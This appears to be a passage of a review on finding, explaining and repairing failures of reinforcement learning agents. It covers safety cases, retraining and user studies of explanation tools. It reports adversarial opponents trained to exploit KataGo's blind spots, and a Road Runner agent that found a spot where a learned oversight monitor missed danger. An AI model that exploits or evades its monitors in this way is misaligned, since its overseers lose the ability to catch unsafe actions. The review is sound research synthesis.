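Predictors can reduce the number of tests needed only if the failures follow a pattern. Lin and colleagues looked for patterns using Prior Random Testing (PRT), which starts from a person's judgement of which configurations are hardest. In Cart-Pole, these configurations start with the cart far from the centre, the pole tilted and both moving fast.

PRT places each new test as far as possible from earlier ones, working through the settings one at a time. Suppose a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. PRT tries 1 next, because it is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test, while 0.5, the middle of the widest gap, is only 0.2 away. It then tries 0.5. This method favours extreme values, which are often the hardest. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley, in the middle of the range, so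 the researchers rearrange the range to put the middle first.

They compared the average number of tests each method needed to find a first failure:

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | PRT | Random testing | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

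MDPFuzz did best on Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the failures and can guide a search towards them. Its figure of 96 excludes 2,000 preparatory runs. PRT's search was centred on the middle of the range, but the failures were somewhat to one side.

The researchers then mapped the failures of agents trained with three algorithms on each of the three smaller tasks, using up to 100,000 tests per agent. Many failures formed continuous blocks of configurations, which lay in the expected hard regions whichever algorithm had trained the agent. Other failures were isolated points scattered among passing tests, often where nobody would expect the task to be hard.

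A failure rule can describe a block of failures but not scattered ones. Suppose that of the 226 Cart-Pole failures, 200 lie in a block where the cart starts far to the left and moving left, and 26 are scattered. A rule for the block can catch at most 88% of failures. If the operator excludes the block from use, the failures fall to 26 in 100,000. Writing a rule for each of those 26 would only list known failures and would not catch others like them. Scattered failures also give a search no pattern to follow, so the tester has to estimate the remaining failure rate by random testing outside the block.

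The distinction depends partly on how densely the tester samples. A Cart-Pole start has four settings, so 100,000 evenly spread tests cover only about 18 values of each, and a small block of failures could look like a single point. Lin and colleagues did not map the humanoid's failures. Its starts have 47 settings, and testing every combination of two values per setting would take about 140 trillion tests.

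### Starting from possible harm

A failure rate is only useful if the testers count the right events. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, derive those events from the harm that engineers want to prevent. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as a result of inadequate control instead of looking only for broken parts. Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest, and the process has seven steps:

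1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses are injury, property damage, a damaged drone and a failed mission. The hazards are flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, missing the destination, and failing to recover from an extreme manoeuvre.
2. Divide the mission into subtasks. A single network flies the whole route, so there are no separate components to inspect. The researchers divide the mission by phase into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.
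3. Train the agent on the whole mission, then test it on each subtask.
4. List the unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in some context. For obstacle avoidance, the drone might fail to swerve, swerve when nothing is there, swerve too late, or swerve too weakly.
5. Find the loss scenarios, the circumstances in which these actions occur. Testers add wind, sensor noise or delays and examine the flights that go wrong.
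6. Set safety requirements, such as a maximum wind speed, and decide what to change in training.
7. Make those changes, retrain, and repeat from the second step until the agent meets the requirements.

With one tree in its way, the drone got past it in the following share of 20 flights at each wind speed:

| Wind | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
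| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The main problem was that the drone swerved too weakly. In medium wind, it sometimes swerved too weakly and sometimes too strongly.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in wind up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles are like those in training. Twenty flights are too few to support this. At 95% confidence, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and 19 out of 20 with a rate of up to 22%. If a drone had a 95% chance of passing each tree, and each attempt were independent, it would get past ten trees on only about 60% of its flights. The researchers also count flights as successes in which the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which they define as a hazard and which happened even without wind.

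The analysis revealed that hazard, which a test of deliveries alone would have missed. It also led to 3 million extra training steps at each wind speed and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The researchers do not report whether these changes worked. They acknowledge that the method relies on experts to choose the subtasks and is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario.

### What a safety case requires

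Engineers in many industries present this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. An agent can therefore be safe for one use and not for another, so a failure rate can't support a claim that the agent is safe or unsafe unless the use is stated.

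*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines a safety case for agents that keep learning after deployment. The main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others: the current configuration is safe, the system can change its behaviour without introducing new hazards, it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it cannot make such a change, and that state is itself safe. Someone must also define what "acceptably safe" means and for whom. Bragg and Habli argue that engineers cannot foresee every failure of a learning system, so they need to monitor it for early signs of danger. They also warn that excessive restrictions can make a system less safe by preventing it from taking a better action. They do not specify what evidence would support the four claims.

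*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives more practical guidance by adapting AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The process has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, planning the training and tests, training the agent, verifying it, and deploying it. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they can't tune the agent to pass it.

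Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran 500 more, and then 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle:

| Measure | Requirement | Developers | Verification, random | Verification, near obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
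| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in random trials but broke two of them near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues would send the developers back to the planning stage. The time in unsafe zones is the stronger reason for doing so, because a success rate of 57.6% in 250 trials could easily come from a true rate of 60%. The developers' 60.2% doesn't establish a true rate of at least 60% either. The requirement for unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the researchers compared it with an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even if the average is 15.5.

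Explanations of failures can be used at several points in such a safety case. A failure rule can become a targeted test for the verification team or a limit on where the agent may operate. If developers trace a failure to the reward, they may have to revisit the requirements and the training plan. AMLAS also requires a log of erroneous behaviour during deployment, which for reinforcement learning has to include the sequence of states before each failure. Methods that find decisive moments could help engineers interpret that log. Imrie and colleagues suggest that the team might use the log to identify the action that led to a crash, and then add a shield.

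Several pieces of evidence may be no stronger than one if they share a weakness. A random test that finds no failures, a surrogate that predicts few failures and a model check may all rely on the same simulator, and if it models the wind incorrectly, all three are wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against combining evidence without checking for shared weaknesses. It also asks that a safety case name the version of the agent and the changes that would require a new assessment. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) goes further and does not let evidence from one deployment count towards another.

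The UK's military aviation regulator lists the AMLAS guidance among the sources that applicants may consider when seeking approval for aircraft that use machine learning (MAA, 2025).

### What each side would accept

People who search for failures could reasonably accept an agent once a wide search has stopped finding new kinds of failure and developers have dealt with the known ones. This condition is demanding, but it doesn't measure the remaining risk. People who estimate risk would accept an agent if they had high confidence that its failure rate was below the level at which the expected harm outweighs the benefit. Safety engineers would want the same assurance for each serious hazard, along with limits on use, a monitor that detects when the agent leaves those limits, and a safe response when it does.

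Suppose a delivery robot passes 3,000 random tests, and a search then finds 50 failures in one small block of configurations. The 0.1% upper limit on the failure rate still holds for the test conditions, because the search has not changed the random sample. It applies in use only if the robot meets that block as rarely as it did in the tests, which developers seldom know before deployment. The decision also depends on what happens when the robot fails there. If it drops a parcel, the operator might exclude the block and deploy the robot, but if it runs into a pedestrian, one realistic failure could be enough to refuse deployment, however low the estimated rate.

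## Does retraining on explained failures remove them?

If a robot fails in one small block of configurations and its operator can't keep it out of them, the developer will probably retrain it there. A developer who then says that the problem is fixed could mean any of three things:

- The robot no longer fails in the configurations it practised on.
- It no longer fails in similar configurations that it has not practised on.
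- It has not begun to fail in configurations it used to handle.

The third claim can matter most because ordinary configurations are much more common. Suppose the block makes up 1% of use and the robot fails in half of it. Retraining that removes all of those failures lowers the overall failure rate by 0.5 percentage points. If the robot also starts to fail in 0.51% of other configurations, that gain is lost.

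Few studies test all three. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests the first two. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also tests the first two, on programs that play the board game Go. Kang and colleagues test the second and third.

### Counterexample-guided repair

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between searching for counterexamples (starting states from which an agent fails) and changing the agent so that it no longer fails from them. The method has worked on neural networks outside reinforcement learning, and *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) adapts it to reinforcement learning agents.

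They start from a function c(s) that is negative when state s is unsafe and zero or more when it is safe. For Cart-Pole, c could be the distance left before the edge, 2.4 − |position|. The safety value of a starting state is the worst value the episode reaches:

V(s₀) = min c(sₜ) over all steps t

If the cart's maximum distance from the centre is 2.1 units, V is 0.3. If it is 2.5 units, V is −0.1 and the starting state is a counterexample.

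Calculating V exactly means simulating a whole episode for every small change to the agent's network, which is expensive. Boetius and Leue therefore train a safety critic to estimate V, and they repair the critic together with the agent:

1. Search for counterexamples and add them to a list.
2. Train the critic, requiring it to give a negative value to every listed state from which the agent currently fails.
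3. Train the agent to earn as much reward as it can, requiring the critic's value to be zero or more for every listed state.
4. Run the agent from every listed state. If it still fails from any of them, return to step 2.
5. Search again with the repaired agent, keeping the old counterexamples on the list. Stop when the search finds nothing new.

Without step 2, the critic might rate a failing state as safe, and retraining would then give the agent no signal to change. Also, after the first repair, the critic trains on the new agent's failures and may no longer recognize the old agent's failures as unsafe. Retraining against this critic can then return the agent to its original weights, in which case the loop never ends. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe episodes in the critic's training data.

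If step 5 uses a verifier, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists, a repair that finishes produces an agent that is safe from every starting state in the model. That would settle all three claims about failures. However, the loop may never finish, and neural policies are hard to verify, as König and colleagues found on Cart-Pole. If step 5 uses an ordinary search instead, a finished repair establishes only the first claim, because the search can miss failures.

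Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so their paper gives no success rates and no evidence that the method takes less computation than ordinary retraining. The critic saves simulation in step 3, but the developer still has to train the critic, rerun the listed states and search again in every round.

### Why agents forget safety lessons

An agent can also forget what it learned about danger. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), an agent had to play the video game Pong without ever moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which the researchers defined as a catastrophe. For about four hours, a person watched the agent and blocked every such move, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person and took over. The penalty was larger than any reward the agent could collect in a game,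 so attempting the forbidden move could never increase its total reward.

The agent mastered Pong but went on attempting the move in about 1 episode in 80. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues switched off learning, so that the network's weights stopped changing, and made the agent always take its most probable action instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities:

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
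|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 |
| Random | Off | 0.003 |
| Most probable | Off | 0 |

Random choice can't be the main cause, because removing it while the agent was still learning raised the rate. This may be because, without random choice, an agent takes the forbidden action every time once that action becomes its most probable one. The rate reached zero only when random choice was removed and the agent had also stopped learning.

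The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen stops gaining experience there. Training keeps adjusting its weights for other situations, and because the agent uses the same weights in every situation, the probability of the forbidden move drifts. After the agent had mastered the game, this probability still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Eventually the agent tries the move, receives the penalty and learns to avoid it again.

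Developers can stop the drift by switching off learning before deployment. The agent then keeps whatever probabilities it had at that moment, so they have to test that exact version. Saunders and colleagues preferred to keep the Blocker running permanently, much as the patch in xSRL keeps a safety policy alongside the original one. This worked in Pong, but in Road Runner an agent learned after 16 million frames to die in a part of the screen where an early version of the Blocker did not recognise the danger.

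Later work tries to prevent forgetting during retraining. The simplest way is to keep earlier data in the training set. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) retrains a robot on its original data plus the repairs from every earlier round, then uses the updated robot to collect new failures. It leaves out the actions that led to each failure because the robot learns by imitation and would copy them.

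*AeroRSI* (2026) retrains a drone that follows instructions in ordinary language. Repairs often involve turning, so a drone trained only on repairs starts to turn too much during the rest of the flight. To prevent this, the training also includes states that need no repair, such as early flight and landing, and teaches the drone to keep its existing behavior in them. From the second round on, the training also replays repairs from the previous round.

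Another approach is to limit how much the policy may change. *RADIUM* (2024) retrains on predicted failures while penalising the distance between the new weights and the old ones. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) repaired a simulated car's policy to handle a stretch of road where it lost traction, then removed that stretch and ran the car on the original road, which directly tests the third claim. A repair designed to minimise changes to the policy kept the car in its lane, while a naive repair did not. A policy that stays close to the original may keep some of its faults, so the penalty has to be weak enough to let the agent change where it fails.

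### Known failures and fresh searches

He and colleagues show how much the first claim can overstate the second. They searched for failures with CureFuzz, a fuzzer that favours unfamiliar situations, and recorded everything the agent did. From these recordings they trained a second agent, the challenger. They then retrained the original agent on episodes in which the challenger had earned more reward from the same start. Afterwards they reran the known failures and also searched for new ones with CureFuzz:

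| Task | Failures before | Known failures that remained | Failures in a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

Retraining reduced failures in new cases on every task, but by less than in known cases. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, it removed 98% of the known failures, but a new search after retraining found only 58% fewer failures than the first search. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the reductions were 74% and 31%.

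Average reward also rose on all five tasks, but rare new failures would barely affect that average. He and colleagues did not train a comparison copy of each agent for the same amount of time on other episodes, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

They also used the same tool for both searches. Kang and colleagues, who had compared five fuzzers with random testing, show why this matters. They took a two-legged walking robot that fell in 16 of 1,000 random configurations and made six retrained versions, each using crashes from a different tool. All six were retrained for 50,000 updates. The training data contained 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from ordinary training. Retraining sampled each crash step ten times as often as each ordinary step, so crashes made up slightly more than half of what the robot practised.

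All six tools then ran new 12-hour searches on each version, which was also tested on the 1,000 random configurations. The table shows how the number of crashes changed in two of these searches, and how often the robot fell in the random configurations. New failures are those in configurations that the original robot had handled.

| Source of the crashes | Same tool searches again | Random testing searches | Failures in 1,000 | New failures among them |
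|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | 19 | 15 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | 13 | 9 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 16 | 14 |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | 26 | 20 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | 17 | 13 |

After the robot was repaired using QDFuzz, which searches for many different kinds of crash, random testing found 15% more crashes than before and MDPFuzz found 31% more. QDFuzz looks like the best method if it is also used to test the repair, because the robot had become better at the situations QDFuzz searches for and probably worse at others.

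Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes led to fewer crashes in all six searches, though this tool had found 85 crashes before retraining, compared with 8,952 for MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its crashes. They did come from more varied starting configurations than the other tools' crashes, but the falls were much alike, and QDFuzz produced the most varied falls. Variety in the starting configurations may therefore matter more for retraining than variety in the falls, although one task is weak evidence.

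The last two columns are more worrying. Retraining on crashes from SeqDivFuzz fixed 14 of the robot's original 16 failures in the 1,000 configurations but introduced 14 new ones, leaving the total at 16. Every version shows a similar pattern, so retraining mostly replaced one set of failures with another. Any small change to the weights might have caused some of these differences, and a version retrained only on ordinary steps would have shown how many.

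The two measures of ordinary performance also disagree. After retraining on crashes from random testing, the robot fell 26 times in the 1,000 configurations, up from 16, but a 12-hour random search found 8% fewer crashes. The first result could be chance, because there were so few failures. The second depends on how many tests fit into 12 hours. Before any retraining, random testing found 4,399 crashes in this experiment, just over half as many as in the main experiment on the same task. A failure rate from a large random sample would be easier to interpret than either result.

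### Retrained Go programs

The longest record of retraining on a well-understood failure comes from KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent trained only to beat KataGo. The opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. The opponent otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs, and beginners can easily learn to defend against its attack.

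KataGo's developer began retraining it in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its games against itself started from positions with such rings, and later a few tenths of a percent did. This resembles retraining from a mix of critical states and ordinary starts. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network released in May 2023 beat the original opponent in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without searching ahead.

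Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents against the retrained networks. They also tried a stronger defence of their own, with nine rounds in which an opponent learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat that opponent. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest opponent.

The table shows how often the opponents won. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

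| KataGo version | Opponent | Visits | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 6% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
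| After nine rounds | Last opponent of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Opponent trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Opponent trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

The nine-round experiment supports replay as a remedy for forgetting. KataGo kept beating opponents from earlier rounds, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to training data that still included games against them.

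The second claim fails because most of the new attacks still capture a ring, and the differences in its size or in the stones inside it hardly matter to a human player. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that even the separately trained opponent uses a ring attack. People had a good explanation of the failure, but KataGo received only examples of it and did not learn the general idea. More examples may not be enough, since the nine-round version trained on far more of them.

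Tseng and colleagues also replaced the type of neural network, in case the old one was bad at judging large shapes. The new program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that exposes their shared blind spots.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing one in return. The attack shows that KataGo can fail in situations not used for retraining, but it doesn't show that retraining caused the failure.

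### Whether a trained opponent is too harsh a test

Most agents never face opponents like these. A robot may have to handle wind and parked cars, for example, but neither is trained to exploit its weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues let their opponents query a fixed copy of KataGo's network without limit and train until they found a weakness. The separately trained opponent used less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo's training, but this was still over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

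A win rate of 81% against such an opponent also doesn't measure how often KataGo loses to ordinary players. For a parking agent, fresh random configurations are a better test of the second claim, and retraining on a fixed set of failures may do quite well on that test. Tseng and colleagues find that defending against any attack that does not adapt takes few resources.

The harsh test is still appropriate when people have a reason to exploit the agent, as with a program that detects malware. Attackers don't always need a computer, because a human expert on the research team learned to carry out several of the attacks by hand. For other agents, the Go results are a warning that explaining a failure correctly and retraining on it may not remove it. KataGo's developer described the problem correctly and trained on it for over a year, but a hard enough search could still find the same kind of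 failure.

### A fair comparison

None of these experiments shows whether explaining failures makes retraining more effective. Cheng and colleagues came close when they compared RICE with restarts from random states, but they scored the agents by reward. Kang and colleagues used equal budgets and fresh tests but did not use explanations.

A test that could settle the question would start with three copies of the same agent and give each a different set of extra training situations:

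| Copy | Extra training situations |
|---|---|
| Explained failures | New situations built from an explanation, such as starts that match a failure rule |
| Unexplained failures | Failing configurations from the same search, used as found |
| Random situations | Configurations drawn as often as they occur in use |

All three copies would also train on the same share of ordinary episodes, to limit forgetting. Each should get the same number of network updates and simulated steps, counting the steps used to find and explain the failures. Otherwise a method that needs thousands of extra runs to explain a failure would appear to need less simulation than it does.

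Before retraining, the researchers would rerun all the failures with the current agent to remove labels that no longer apply, then set some failures aside for testing. Near-copies have to stay on the same side of this split. Otherwise, the test would measure whether retraining fixes the failures it used, while appearing to measure whether it fixes unseen ones. Xu and colleagues take a similar precaution by counting only novel failures.

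Each copy would then face four tests:

- the failures it practised on
- the failures set aside, and new ones found by a tool that supplied no training cases
- a large random sample of configurations, the same for every copy and for the original agent
- the ordinary task, scored by reward

Evaluators should record which failures in the random sample disappeared and which are new, because the total can stay the same even when many old failures are replaced by new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1.6% to 0.8%, a standard comparison of two independent samples needs about 2,900 configurations for each version of the agent, nearly three times as many as Kang and colleagues used. Rarer failures would require more configurations, or the importance sampling that Uesato and colleagues used. Evaluators should also repeat the whole experiment with several agents,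 because two training runs with the same data can produce different results.

If the explained copy had fewer fresh failures than the unexplained one, and no more new failures in the random sample, the explanation would have been worth producing. If the two did equally well and both beat the random copy, the search was useful but the explanation added nothing to retraining. If the random copy did as well as the other two, the agent needed only more training.

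## What practitioners need and whether explanations help them

An explanation that adds nothing to retraining may still help someone decide what to do about the agent. Suppose a delivery drone sometimes clips trees in strong wind. Four groups of people face different decisions:

- Developers decide what to change, such as the reward, the sensors or the training situations.
- Safety engineers decide whether the drone may fly at all, and up to what wind speed.
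- Operators decide during a flight whether to take over, sometimes within seconds.
- People who live under the route can't change the drone, but they may have to decide whether to accept the service or how to respond after an accident.

A developer can spend a day studying one failed flight, while an operator needs to know beforehand what to watch for.

### What ten practitioners wanted

For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who often used explanation methods in their work on reinforcement learning. The interviewees worked in recommendation systems, game agents, research, wind farms and automated driving.

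One of their goals was to find bad decisions. Watching the agent is not enough, because a decision that looks strange may be a mistake or cleverer than what a person would do.

Practitioners also wanted to learn an agent's limitations so that they could improve it. One practitioner's car kept hitting others in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the car was treating roundabouts as intersections and failing to find traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another practitioner found that a game agent was focusing on irrelevant background, suspected a misleading reward setting and changed the algorithm, which solved the problem. Both repairs came from real projects, but the evidence is the practitioners' own accounts, which don't include failure rates from before and after the changes.

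The third goal was to help end users judge when to rely on the agent. If a car keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses, the driver needs to know whether the car has calculated that it will not hit the pedestrian or has failed to detect them.

The practitioners had four main complaints about existing methods:

- Some explanations were superficial. One practitioner had copied a neural policy into a decision tree, as VIPER does. The tree gave obvious reasons for simple behaviour and wrong ones for sophisticated behaviour.
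- Some methods worked only in certain situations. One explained an agent well on the first level of a video game but not in other games.
- Some explanations were plausible but probably false. According to one, a car accelerated because the next traffic light was about to turn green. The practitioner doubted that the policy could work this out and suspected that the road simply went downhill.
- Some were too abstract. One practitioner had to teach end users how to read saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, and the users still couldn't tell how those parts affected the decision.

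Plausible but false explanations are especially dangerous in safety work because they can make an agent seem more capable than it is. The methods that drew these complaints had learned from explanations written by human observers, so they described what a person would have thought in the agent's place.

Ten people who already use explanations are a small and favourable sample, and they mostly described the needs of developers. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023) draws on a wider group of 36 people from Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes, but it concerns machine learning in general. Nineteen of the 36 were data scientists, while only two were safety engineers and two were certification engineers, so even this wider group included few people who approve systems.

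### An explanation tool built from the interviews

Wu and colleagues then built LangXRL, which explains an agent's decisions in ordinary language. It detects the objects in the agent's view, hides one of them and measures how much the agent's choice of action changes:

influence of object i = D( π(· | history) , π(· | history with i hidden) )

Here π gives the probability of each action, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. Suppose a car has a 90% chance of braking. If hiding a pedestrian lowers this to 20% and hiding a parked van lowers it only to 88%, then the pedestrian has a large influence on the car's decision and the van has little.

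LangXRL links these influences across time steps, so it can also detect indirect ones, such as a pedestrian who makes the car ahead brake. It then fills in a template to produce an explanation, for example that the agent saw a pedestrian moving right and braked to avoid them. Users can test an explanation by editing what the agent observed and seeing whether its action changes.

Wu and colleagues tested LangXRL with seven developers and seven end users, using a driving task and a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. They compared it with a method trained on human explanations. In each task, they overrode the agent's decisions at ten time steps and asked the developers to find abnormal behaviour. In the driving task, the developers found 61 of the 70 altered decisions (87%) with LangXRL, compared with 66% with the other method. Using LangXRL, the developers also reported 33 decisions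 that had not been altered, and other practitioners agreed that 27 of them were abnormal.

Decisions that researchers have altered are probably easier to find than an agent's real mistakes. One developer noticed the altered decisions because LangXRL highlighted a unit's low health, which normally makes it hide, while the unit attacked. The explanation did not match the action because the researchers had overridden the agent's choice. When a policy makes its own mistake, the action follows from what influenced it, so the explanation may look consistent.

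All 14 participants then controlled one vehicle or unit alongside the agents. They reached their destination without a collision in 90.3% of driving episodes after using LangXRL and in 68.4% after using the other method. In StarCraft II, their teams won 65.2% of games after LangXRL and 51.5% after the other method. Everyone used both methods, so practice may have helped if they used LangXRL second. LangXRL also came with replays and an interactive interface, while the other method provided only text, so the gain may not come from the explanations themselves.

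One user learned from LangXRL that the car always ignored bicycles coming from the right and would hit them. An operator could act on that failure condition, though the study did not measure how often it occurred. Other participants struggled to use the editing function, especially in long episodes where they didn't know what to change first. One asked for a way to alter the network and training settings and see the effect on learning, because he still didn't know how to correct a bad decision after finding it.

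### Finding the cause of a failure

Operators usually can't retrain an agent, but they may be able to change its surroundings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate images of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to do what the user wanted.

The user first names the action the agent should have taken. A world model predicts the state that would have followed. A second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, works backwards from that state to the one before it:

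P( previous state | next state, action )

The resulting image shows a situation in which the agent would have been expected to take the desired action. For instance, if someone has moved a stove, the image might show it in its old place.

The researchers recruited 70 people online and showed them four videos of agents failing to make coffee, or making it inefficiently, in a simple game world. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't work out the answer from common sense. Everyone saw four snapshots from each video, and 37 participants also saw the generated image for each snapshot. All participants had to pick the object that had caused the problem and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly.

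| Change that caused the problem | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant in every case. The group with generated images also reported a lower workload and took about the same time, 3.55 minutes per video against 3.68.

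The task suited this kind of explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that it would fail when something moved. The generated images tended to show that layout, so participants could compare the two pictures and look for the difference. The researchers also made sure that one snapshot showed the moment when the agent first went wrong. A real investigator would have to find that moment, and the cause might be a badly designed reward, which no picture of the surroundings would show.

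The group with generated images also reported more trust. This is hard to count as a benefit, because they had just watched the agents perform badly four times. Some of the extra trust may have been in the error reports rather than the agents, since at least one question was about "the tool". For safety decisions, people need to trust reliable agents more than unreliable ones, but this study had no reliable agents to compare.

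### A structured review

People may also need a procedure for using an explanation. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested one based on the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army developed to assess human decisions. In their version, After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a facilitator guides one or more assessors through seven steps:

1. The facilitator introduces the domain, such as the rules of a game.
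2. The facilitator tells the assessors what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what should have happened.
4. An assessor says what the agent actually did.
5. The assessor gives a reason for it.
6. The assessor notes any lesson from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws general lessons from all of them.

The agent played a version of StarCraft II in which two sides buy buildings that produce troops over at most 40 rounds. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings and banelings beat marines. The explanation showed the tree of possible futures that the agent had considered. Participants, who knew this kind of game, had to find faults in the agent's reasoning, such as a predicted future in which marines defeat banelings.

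Everyone could see the game and the full explanation, but only one group used the review process. That group was more likely to find each fault in the study, almost six times as likely on average, and reported fewer false faults for each real one it found.

This suggests that some disappointing user studies may have tested a useful explanation without giving participants a useful procedure for applying it. Starting each review with what should have happened is also like checking an episode against a safety requirement. But reviewing decisions one by one takes time, and someone still has to choose which episodes to review.

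Researchers have since adapted the process. In *How Far Are We?* (2023), students used it to assess ChatGPT's faults, with added questions about their causes and consequences. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a mission from the person's and the agent's viewpoints side by side. Users can ask a language model why, for example, the agent kept chopping wood after the team had enough, and it answers from a record of events and information about the agent. Users need to check these answers because they could be plausible but false, like the explanations that practitioners complained about.

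### Different explanations for different situations

More explanation doesn't always help. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two kinds on 124 people with no background in AI. One was a set of saliency maps, and the other was a chart that split each Q-value by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Each Q_c is the future reward of type c that the agent expects. In a made-up driving example, changing lanes is worth 6 points for speed and −3 for collisions, a total of 3. Staying in lane is worth 2.5 and −0.2, a total of 2.3. The agent prefers to change lanes because the total is higher, but only the separate values show that it accepts a higher expected collision penalty in return for speed.

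Participants watched an agent choose which of four parts of a map to attack. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted its choice before seeing the answer and any explanation. One group saw both kinds of explanation, two groups each saw one kind, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent worked.

The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. Only eight participants noticed a fault in the agent's value estimates, and all eight had seen the reward charts. The estimates included heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when the agent was attacking enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training, when the agent explored at random and sometimes attacked friendly units. The estimates still reflected those attacks, although the finished agent no longer explored.

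Predictions showed a less consistent benefit:

- In four situations, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.
- In three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. Some people in that group tried to use every piece of information, while the control group relied on simpler reasoning that happened to be right.
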